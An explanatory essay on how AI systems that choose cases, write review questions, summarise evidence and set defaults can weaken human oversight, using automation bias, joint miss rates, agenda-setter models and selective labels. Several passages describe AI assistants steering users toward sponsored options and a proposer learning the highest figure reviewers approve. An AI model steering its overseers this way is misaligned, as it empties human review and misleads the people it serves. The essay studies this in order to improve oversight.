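# When AI Systems Set the Questions That Human Reviewers Answer

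## The parts of a human review and who controls each

In human oversight of AI, a person watches a system's outputs and steps in when something is wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines it as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", usually while the system is running, to reduce its risks sufficiently. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The reviewer is the person who should use their own judgement to check the outputs.

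A reviewer rarely sees a system's whole output. Someone first chooses the cases, words the questions and attaches the documents. This work is question-setting, and an AI system can do it. Sometimes it is the same system whose output the reviewer is checking.

For example, a benefits office might receive 10,000 claims. An AI system scores every claim for fraud and sends the 500 with the highest scores to staff. It also drafts the form that staff fill in for each claim and summarises the file, so that nobody has to read forty pages of bank statements. A member of staff then decides whether to stop the payment. Officially, the office has made 500 human decisions, while the other 9,500 claims go through without anyone looking at them.

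The office is invented, but parts of it exist. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. The DWP said in a written answer of October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It already has a model that screens requests for advance payments. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the DWP put that model's direct savings at under £5.0m over three years, from around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff reviewed and rejected. The model had flagged all of these requests, so the figure does not measure what it let through.

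Offices have decent reasons for working this way. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking 10,000 claims takes 5,000 hours of staff time, while checking 500 takes 250. A fixed list of questions also means that every file gets the same treatment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test on default judgments, which are court rulings against people who have not answered a claim. An assistant that worked through the legal requirements one at a time raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time per requirement by over 25%. AI-structured review can be better than unaided review, at least on the questions it includes.

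### Six parts of a review

A human review has six parts: which cases the reviewer sees, what questions the reviewer must answer about them, what evidence comes with them, which answers are possible, when and how quickly the reviewer must answer, and what happens to the answer afterwards. An AI system may control any or all of these.

Of the parts of a review, selection has the most effect in the benefits office. If staff picked claims at random, they would still sometimes see a type of fraud that the model does not detect. When the model picks, it gives those claims low scores, so they don't reach the people who might have recognised the fraud. An office can reduce this problem by continuing some ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) tested this in a simulation of checks on the main US food benefit. With an AI that flagged only 60% of the errors it could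 in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate when only the AI's flags were reviewed, compared with 25 when ordinary review also covered unflagged cases.

The wording of the form also affects what a reviewer notices. Suppose the main question is whether the declared income matches the bank records. A conscientious officer can answer it correctly 500 times and never consider whether the office is underpaying the claimant, or whether six claims share one address. The process gives no one an occasion to notice those errors. Forms that people write have gaps too, but if one model produced both the fraud score and the form, the two will probably have the same gaps, and then the form cannot make up for what the score misses.

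The officer knows the case through the summary and can easily overlook a document it leaves out. People often miss such omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements. A summary can also make a shaky claim look solid. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "uncertainty laundering" when weakly supported output is turned into a polished document that no longer shows how uncertain it is. A fraud score at the top of the page is a further influence on the officer. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, lists over-reliance on risk scores among the predictable habits of fraud examiners, along with a preference for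 familiar fraud patterns.

The permitted answers limit what a reviewer can report. An officer who thinks "I can't tell until I've phoned the landlord" but has only two buttons, fraud and no fraud, must still choose one. Having so few options can also hide changes in a reviewer's judgment. In a British trial of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, readers could choose "recall", "no recall" or either of two hesitant answers in between. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reanalysed the data in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They found that when readers had hesitated over healthy patients without the software, they tended to move closer to a correct "no recall" with it. A two-button form would have recorded no change when a reader moved from "probably no recall" to "no recall".

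Time is easier to measure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A system that controls timing can set this pace, for example by releasing 50 claims at four in the afternoon. It can also show its score before or after the officer has formed a view.

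The last part of a review is what happens to the answer. If the officer ticks "no fraud", the payment may resume, or the claim may come back next month with the same score. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome, and an officer can easily have one without the other. The records may not show whether the officer has real authority. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is ceremonial. They recommend checking whether reviewers could alter outcomes.

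Langer and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions. Hiring diligent staff meets the last condition. It does little to give reviewers knowledge if the AI controls which cases, questions and evidence they see, and little to give them power if the AI controls which answers they can give and what happens as a result.

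### Automation bias

So far the officer has made no mistakes, and the procedure has caused the trouble. But people also work differently when a machine has assessed the case first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its failure to flag anything, instead of checking for oneself. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase to research by Mosier and colleagues on pilots in a simulated flight, and separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite better evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to check something because the machine didn't flag it. An officer makes the first kind of error by stopping a payment because the score is high, although the file explains the odd deposit, and the second by overlooking an undeclared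 job because the summary doesn't mention it.

Wrong AI suggestions can cause many errors of commission. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong on 12 of the 40 main cases, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic, but they are strong evidence that wrong suggestions make readers less accurate.

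The best evidence here on omission is the follow-up that Alberdi and colleagues ran after the British trial. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of X-rays with the software's marks available. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose a set in which the software missed 20 of them. The software left no marks at all on nine of those 20. Readers recalled these nine patients in 21% of their decisions, compared with 46% for 19 other readers who saw the same X-rays without the software.

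Some of those cancers may have been impossible for anyone to see. Without the six most doubtful cases, the figures were 33% and 54%. The researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, and the software failed far more often than its users were used to, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain. Still, these were practising film readers who had been told to study the films as usual, and a blank printout seems to have reassured them.

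Alberdi and colleagues think laziness is too simple an explanation for this bias, and they found it among users who said they distrusted the tool. A sensitive tool also produces many false alarms, and checking them takes time and attention away from looking for what it missed. Readers may also notice a faint sign but want stronger evidence before acting on it because the tool did not mark it. Reminding readers to be careful solves neither problem. In a randomised trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

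### Independent checks and the conditional catch rate

All this matters because a reviewer is useful only where the AI is wrong. An independent check is one whose failures do not tend to fall on the same cases as the failures of the system it checks. The number that captures this is the joint miss rate, the share of bad cases that get past both:

joint miss rate = P(AI misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the AI missed)

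Suppose the AI misses 10% of bad cases and the reviewer, working alone, would miss 20%. If their failures are unrelated, the reviewer also misses 20% of what the AI missed, so 2% of bad cases (10% × 20%) get past both. If the reviewer instead misses 80% of what the AI missed, 8% get past both. The conditional catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, drops from 80% to 20%. In the benefits office, it is zero for bad claims outside the 500 because nobody looks at them.

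Organisations usually track how accurate the reviewer is and how often the reviewer and the AI agree. Neither number gives the joint miss rate. Here are three reviewers who each examine the same 1,000 bad cases as an AI, which misses 100 of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Only the AI misses | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Only the reviewer misses | 180 | 120 | 60 |
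| Both catch | 720 | 780 | 840 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 86% |
| Joint miss rate | 2% | 8% | 2% |

A and B are equally accurate, yet four times as many bad cases get past both B and the AI as get past both A and the AI. B and C agree with the AI equally often, yet the number of bad cases that get through again differs fourfold. Agreement over a whole caseload is even less informative, because most claims are honest and both the reviewer and the AI pass them. In the mammography experiment, a real example of this problem, 73% of all decisions made with the software were correct, but only 21% of those on unmarked cancers were.

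A tool and a human reader can miss the same cases even if the tool has no influence on the reader, because some cases are hard for both. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the probability that both miss something when searching separately as the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance term. The term is positive when the cases one is more likely to miss tend to be those the other is more likely to miss.

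They also give a made-up but realistic example in which the reader sees the tool's output. Nine in ten cancers are easy and the rest are difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When the tool misses a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. Overall, the tool misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader 18.9%, close to the 10% and 20% above. Multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of 2.0%, but calculating it separately for easy and difficult cases gives a total of 4.8%, and the difficult cases account for more than three quarters of that. Improving the tool tenfold on easy cases barely helps the pair, lowering the reader's miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

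A second AI is probably not a better check than a person if it resembles the first. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at telling real images from synthetic ones in a study of legal evidence. Whether one model was right correlated strongly with whether another was right (0.66 to 0.84), but only weakly with whether people were (0.26 to 0.34). This favours human reviewers, but it applies to people and models judging separately. When one sees the other's answer first, either can copy it. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model gave every one of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first.

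Their proposed remedy is for a hospital to record the clinician's unaided judgement and the model's output on the same cases, then count the cases in each of the four groups in the table's first four rows. In their worked example, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so if the two made errors independently, both would be wrong on 0.71%. In the example, both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice that. A reliable count needs many cases. At those error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass their proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. They know of no published count of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

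## Why the party that sets the question can decide the answer

Political scientists and economists have long studied how one party can control a decision that another party formally makes. Most of their work concerns councils, school budgets and companies, where a person with their own plans draws up the proposal. An AI system that picks benefit claims for human review may have no plans, so only part of the theory carries over to it.

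The oldest part of this argument comes from a debate about who runs American towns. In study after study, sociologists found that a few people did, while political scientists found that many people shared power. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that the political scientists had studied who won open disputes and had missed the power to stop a dispute from opening. If a town's largest employer can count on the council never discussing factory smoke, the employer wins without a vote, and a researcher who reads the voting records finds no evidence of its influence. Bachrach and Baratz later used the term nondecision-making for this practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

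Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the term "nondecision" mixes up two situations. Someone may be covertly keeping the smoke off the agenda, or the town's habits and procedures may favour some issues over others without deliberate effort by anyone. A resident with a cough suffers either way, but looking for a person to expose helps only in the first case. The same distinction applies to the benefits office, whose form has no question about underpayment. A manager may have left it out to save money, or a model may have drafted the form from older forms that didn't have it.

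### Take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much an agenda setter can gain in one common case. An official, perhaps a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and makes a single proposal, which voters accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level the official does not control, such as last year's budget or zero.

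Suppose a voter wants to spend 50, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and knows that 20 will be spent if the proposal is rejected. That fallback is 30 too low, so the voter will accept any proposal from 20 to 80. An official who wants 100 therefore proposes 80 and gets it. If the voter could amend the proposal, the voter would change it to 50.

| Fallback | Highest proposal the voter accepts | Result if the voter can amend |
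|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The worse the fallback, the more the official gets. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of a town voting on a new bridge, voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is worse. Letting the official levy some tax without a vote can even make voters better off, because it raises the fallback and weakens the threat. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. Their model predicts that, other things equal, districts that spent little in 1916 would have larger budgets in the 1970s. If rival proposals could compete freely, the fallback should make no difference.

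An approve-or-reject screen is also a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose a benefits office has overpaid a claimant and is recovering the money through monthly deductions. The AI system proposes £80 a month. The officer thinks £50 is right but can only approve or reject, and rejecting sets a default deduction of £20. The officer dislikes both outcomes equally, so they may as well approve. If rejecting also means spending half an hour writing up reasons, and the officer would tolerate another £10 of error to avoid that, they may approve even £90. The approval shows only that the officer found the proposal no worse than rejecting it. If the officer could enter a different figure, the deduction would be £50, as long as they still formed their own view. Approval prompts, in which an AI agent asks a person to allow or refuse an action, can have the same structure.

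An agenda setter who can keep making proposals has even more power over a group. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a setter who wants *w*. These rankings for three voters fit it:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
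| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

Suppose policy *z* is in force. The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each proposal wins by two votes to one. Yet all three voters prefer the original policy, *z*, to the final one, *w*. Foreseeing this outcome doesn't help them avoid it, because if they reject *y* in the first round, the setter can still get them to *x* in the remaining two, and a majority prefers *w* to *x*.

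This result holds only if there is a deadline, because the setter's power shrinks when proposals can continue indefinitely. It also does not hold under rules that give one voter a veto. It therefore applies to review panels that vote by majority, and much less to a single officer. In the earlier example, no number of further proposals would move a voter with consistent views past 80.

### Why a busy superior signs

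Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voter, reviewers usually don't know exactly what every option is worth. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how that can give control to a subordinate. In their model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike. Some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal has formal authority, so she can always overrule the agent, and she does when she has learned which project suits her best. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because it is probably decent and she has nothing better.

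Her expected payoff is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her investigation

Here E is the probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth, and e is the probability that the agent does. B is what the principal's favourite project is worth to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, so α measures how well their interests match.

Say B is 100, α is 0.7, e is 0.9 and E is 0.2. She chooses her own favourite 20% of the time, which is worth 20 on average. She approves the agent's proposal 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), which adds 50.4. If she refused to sign anything she had not investigated, she would get only the 20, so signing is rational, although it gives the agent real authority over most of her decisions.

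Overload makes this more common, because every extra subordinate takes some of the principal's attention and lowers E. Urgency does the same, and if she trusts the agent enough, she will sign without checking at all. She also checks less when the agent is better. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is (1 − αe) × B, which is 37 with the figures above and falls to 14.5 if α rises to 0.95. So a reviewer who checks less as the system improves may be responding sensibly to the smaller benefit, without any automation bias.

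Losing control can even benefit the principal, because an agent who expects her to interfere has less reason to investigate. Suppose she raises E to 0.5 and the discouraged agent's e drops to 0.4. Her payoff before costs is then 64, compared with 70.4 when she checked less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm in their model does best with an overloaded superior, because the agent can trust her not to interfere.

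That argument for light checking mostly fails for AI. A fraud model's scoring does not get worse when officers overrule it. If e stays at 0.9, raising E to 0.5 increases the payoff before costs from 70.4 to 81.5, and the only reason not to do so is the cost of checking.

An uninformed principal still has some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would harm her, and the agent can supply verifiable information about it, she can refuse to sign until the agent has ruled that project out. A benefits officer could likewise refuse to stop a payment until the file contains documents that rule out an innocent explanation.

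### Steering with questions

An AI assistant can ask a series of questions before anyone decides. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) treat each question as dividing the remaining options into groups. The user sees each group's average value to them and picks the best group. The assistant then divides that group, and so on until one option is left. The platform behind the assistant knows what it gains from each option, but not what each is worth to the user.

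Suppose an assistant helps a diner choose among four restaurants. To the diner, A and C are worth 0, B is worth 4 and D is worth 9. The platform earns most from A, then B, then C, and least from D. If the assistant first asks "B or something else?", the diner compares B's 4 with the others' average of 3 and takes B, even though D is worth more than twice as much. If the assistant first asks "A or something else?", the diner declines A. The diner would then decline B too, because C and D average 4.5, and ends up at D whatever the assistant asks next.

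This steering has a limit. No series of questions can lead the diner to an option worth less than 3.25, the average of all four, so the assistant can't steer the diner to A or C. But the limit holds only while the assistant shows every option. If it can hide options, and the diner neither knows about them nor can go elsewhere, it can show only A and the diner will take it. When diners might leave, hiding options becomes a bad strategy for the platform. A benefits officer is more like the diner who can't leave, because the officer has no list of what the system left out and no other source of cases.

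The platform doesn't know the diner's tastes. When it opened with A, its most profitable restaurant, it lost its only chance to sell B. Banchio and colleagues prove that any fixed plan of questions can earn almost nothing from some users compared with what the platform could have earned if it knew their tastes. If the platform instead picks its first recommendation at random, with better odds for more profitable options, it is guaranteed to earn on average at least 1/(n − 1) of that amount when there are n options. That is a third for four restaurants and a ninth for ten.

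In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio calls randomness the only way to ensure a minimum level of effectiveness whatever the user's tastes, and suggests that this complicates demands for full algorithmic transparency. But the guarantee covers the platform's payoff, not the user's. Randomising helps both if that payoff reflects the user's interests, but if the payoff is advertising revenue, it lets the platform steer users more reliably.

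The diners in this model look only one question ahead and know every average exactly. Real people reason less neatly, and experiments such as *Is That Clear?* (2026), whose assistant asked about only two of the three parts of a decision, examine how they respond. There is good evidence that an assistant can steer people towards a sponsor's products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly and randomly marked as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the fifth expected by chance. When an AI agent tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, and most participants did not notice any steering. The agents could use any kind of persuasion, so the result does not isolate the effect of their questions.

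### When the system only makes errors

Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that the setter model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process, and that predicting an outcome requires specifying what the setter wants. A fraud model may have no aim beyond its training objective, but it can still make systematic errors, such as proposing deductions that are too high for people with irregular wages.

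The officer in the earlier example, who thinks £50 is right and faces a default of £20, approves anything from £20 to £80, whatever the reason for the proposal. If the model habitually proposes £70 for people with irregular wages, the officer approves it every time. With a default of £40, the officer would reject £70, because £40 is closer to £50. A bad default therefore lets more errors through even without a conflict of interest. The prediction that the model will propose £80, the top of the range, does assume that it is trying to get a high figure approved.

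A system can pursue that aim without intending to. If developers train it to maximise the money that approved deductions bring in, it will tend to learn the highest figure that officers will accept, and the outcome will be the same as in the superintendent's case. Training it to match careful officers' own figures doesn't create this pressure. The office or vendor that chooses the objective and the default can also have the conflict of interest. Salvi and colleagues' AI agents, for example, had nothing to gain from book sales themselves.

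The case for approving unchecked proposals also still holds, since α can be below 1 because the agent has other goals or makes errors. But the principal needs to know α, and an average can mislead her. An α of 0.7 could be 0.8 for the four in five claimants with steady wages and 0.3 for the rest. With the earlier figures, a little more checking would be worth 28 for the steady earners and 73 for the others. A principal who knows only the average will check both groups equally and keep approving poor proposals about claimants without steady wages.

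Other results from Aghion and Tirole do depend on conflicting goals. In their model, an agent whose goals differ enough from the principal's does better by withholding information from her. A system that drops a bank statement from a summary by mistake has no such motive, so an officer who asks for the statement will probably get it. The route from *z* to *w* also requires a setter who chooses each proposal in order to reach *w*.

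The order of questions affects the answer even when whoever sets it has no aim. An assistant that opens with B out of habit sends the diner to B even if nobody earns anything from it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted steering in users' conversations with AI systems, and found successful attempts in 18.3% of turns and failed ones in 24.6%. Those counts do not show whether a conflict of interest lay behind the suggestions. The guarantee for randomising assumes a platform with a payoff, but random order can also break a harmful habit. If the assistant picks its opening restaurant at random, the diner reaches D three times in four instead of never. A diner whose assistant already opened with D would be worse off under random order.

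Unintentional errors are easier to correct in one respect. If the office raises the default deduction from £20 to £40, a model that proposes £70 by mistake will keep proposing it, and officers will start rejecting it. A proposer trying to get the highest possible figure approved will instead lower its proposal to £60, which officers will approve.

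## Triage queues: which cases reach a person

An officer can reject a bad proposal only if it reaches them, and in the benefits office, 9,500 of the 10,000 claims never reach an officer. The office uses a triage queue, in which a system scores and orders all the cases so that people examine only some of them, or examine some of them first. The cases the system never sends to a person are the unreviewed remainder.

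### From score to closure

A queue starts with a score, such as the estimated probability of fraud, which the model calculates from the data on a claim. Facts outside that data can't affect the score. For example, if the office doesn't record who owns the flats that claimants rent, the score can't reflect that one landlord has invented twelve tenants.

The office then needs a cut-off. It can review every claim that scores above, say, 0.6, so that the workload rises and falls with the number of suspicious claims. Or it can review the 500 highest-scoring claims each month, which keeps the workload constant but changes the score a claim needs to enter the queue. During a wave of fraud, this second method leaves out claims that staff would have reviewed in a quieter month.

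When staff can investigate only so many cases, a score threshold can end up working as a ranking. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to score calls to its child-protection hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff sent around 45% of the calls in its data for investigation both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could. The tool did change which families got a visit.

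Staff normally work from the top of the list down, and they know what a low position means. An officer who has found fraud in half of the first hundred claims may open claim 480 expecting no fraud, and so read it faster.

Queues often have a deadline too. Suppose the office must pay or stop each claim within five days, and two officers are off sick. Staff get through 430 of the 500 claims, and when the time runs out the system pays the other 70. If it closes those 70 with the code that officers use when they find nothing wrong, the records will show 500 reviews, and nobody will be able to tell which 70 never took place. If the office later trains a new model on these records, the training data will also label those 70 claims as cleared by an officer.

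### Ranking by harm, routing by confidence

The benefits office ranks claims by predicted harm, so the likelier the fraud, the sooner a person looks. Other systems use the model's own confidence. They act on the cases where the model is confident and send people the ones where it is unsure. The two rules treat the same claims very differently:

| Model's estimate of fraud | Truth | Ranked by predicted harm | Routed by confidence |
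|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Honest | An officer reviews the claim | The system stops the payment |
| 50% | Could be either | An officer reviews it if there is time | An officer reviews it |
| 2% | Fraudulent | The system pays | The system pays |

Both rules miss the fraud in the bottom row. Routing by confidence also keeps the honest claimant in the top row from reaching a person who could help, because the model is confident and wrong. That rule works well only if confident errors are rare, which can depend on technical choices that reviewers never hear about.

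In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. The model ran in eight setups, for example with or without worked examples in its instructions. Its agreement with the coders was similar in all eight, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends a label to a person if its confidence score is below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels, depending on the setup.

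In the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of the labels. The unflagged labels matched the coders 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels, so the rule picked out weaker answers. But about 126 of roughly 365 errors were in unflagged labels, which no person would have seen. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, almost every score was close to one. The rule then flagged only 0.9% of the labels, and about 372 of 378 errors would have gone unreviewed.

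The way the experiment extracted the score may partly explain that second result. When the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point in the text before the final answer. An "error" here means only that the model and the coders disagreed, and the coders may sometimes have been wrong. Yorke had nobody review the flagged labels, so the experiment measures which cases would reach a reviewer but not how many errors the reviewer would catch. The error rates of a 2024 model don't apply to current ones, but an office with a newer model still has to test its confidence score.

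An office could instead run the model several times and send people the cases where the answers differ. In Yorke's experiment, this method would have missed more than half of the default setup's errors. All eight setups agreed on 908 questions, but their shared label differed from the coders' on 191 of them. The setups were all versions of one model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

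### The misses that nobody counts

Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the 500 in the queue include 150 of them. For simplicity, assume also that staff review the whole queue and judge every claim correctly.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not reviewed | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Staff see only the claims in the top row. Their hit rate, the share of reviewed claims that turn out to be fraudulent, is 30%, compared with 2% if they had picked claims at random. They also see 350 false alarms, and some of those claimants will complain. They never see the frauds the model missed, so it looks excellent to them.

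The model's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of all frauds that it sends to review. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75%. But an analyst who has only the reviewed claims will calculate 100%, because the model flagged all 150 frauds among them. The analyst would get the same result if the model had missed 5,000 frauds.

A manager who relies on these figures can easily make things worse. If the manager cuts the queue to the top 300 claims, which contain 120 frauds, the hit rate rises to 40% and staff save 100 hours. The analyst still reports 100% recall, although true recall has fallen to 60%.

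Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the more thorough examination that would show whether the test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

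But those 5 missed cases came from only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. If the other nine tenths are similar, there are about 50 missed cases in all. Scaling up the patients with abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 caught cases, so the scan's real sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. It is also very unstable when the biopsies find few missed cases, as is usual in screening. In the example, finding one missed case instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers point to a real study of a swab test for cervical cancer, with 435 participants, that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. The benefits office can't make the correction at all, because its staff check none of the 9,500 claims outside the queue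 and so have no results to scale up. It would need results for some of those claims, such as a random sample.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI system on past mammograms, including those of women with interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Judged only on the cancers that screening had found, the new version would have seemed better at detecting cancer. The upgrade did not improve results for interval cancers, where help was most needed, although no system could score them all highly because some are not visible at the time of the scan.

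### Retraining on the reviewers' answers

A year later, the benefits office retrains its model on its own records. Claims where an officer found fraud count as fraudulent, and all others count as clean, including the 50 frauds that nobody looked at. What happens next depends on where those 50 were. Suppose the original model underrated claims that involve a new private tenancy:

| Kind of claim | Claims | Frauds | Reviewed | Frauds found | True fraud rate | Fraud rate in the records |
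|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an undeclared job | 250 | 130 | 250 | 130 | 52% | 52% |
| New private tenancy | 300 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Irregular wages | 200 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| All others | 9,250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Tenancy claims are four times as likely to be fraudulent as claims from people with irregular wages, but in the records they appear less likely to be. So if next year's claims are similar, the retrained model will fill the queue with the same mix, and staff will again find 150 frauds. If it used the true rates, it would send them 250 tenancy claims and none from people with irregular wages, and they would find about 180 frauds.

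If 50 more people with irregular wages apply, they take the last 50 places in the queue, and tenancy claims drop out. Because nobody reviews those claims, that year's records will show no tenancy fraud, which will seem to prove that there was none.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the underlying difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of defendants. This makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would have decided better than the judge. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as the closely related problem in medicine.

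A model sometimes inherits the errors in past decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies two conditions under which it typically does: the developers train it to predict the human decision itself, or they assume that the outcome is zero for everyone the human did not select. The benefits office made this assumption when it counted unreviewed claims as clean.

Suppose it had left those claims out and trained only on the 500 that staff reviewed. In that group, 10 of the 50 tenancy claims are fraudulent, which gives the correct rate of 20%. But if the model picked those 50 because they also had large cash deposits, they may not be typical, and the 20% may not apply to other tenancy claims. If the queue contains no tenancy claims, it provides no data on their fraud rate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on selected cases can end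 up arbitrarily far from the model that retraining on everyone's outcomes would produce.

A visa tool used by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is a documented case of a feedback loop, though the account of the loop comes from the groups that took the government to court. The "streaming tool" rated applications by how much scrutiny they needed, but caseworkers still decided every application. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, argued that visa refusal rates helped determine which nationalities were listed as suspect. The BBC reported in August 2020 that, according to the two groups, the tool used this list, applications rated red were less likely to succeed, and those results then reinforced the list.

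A person decided every case in the visa queue, but the labels were a problem because they recorded refusals that, the claimants said, the red rating had already influenced. The claimants also cited a 2017 inspection report that called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The government withdrew the tool before a court could rule on it, so no court determined how strong the feedback loop was. The dispute does suggest that a feedback loop can form even when a person decides every case.

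### Breast screening in Sweden

Triage can also work well. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Scans that scored 10, 7.2% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. Scans that the software failed to process also went to two.

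In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The radiologists also used their own judgment about the scans the software rated riskiest, roughly the top 1%. They were instructed to call back these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of them.

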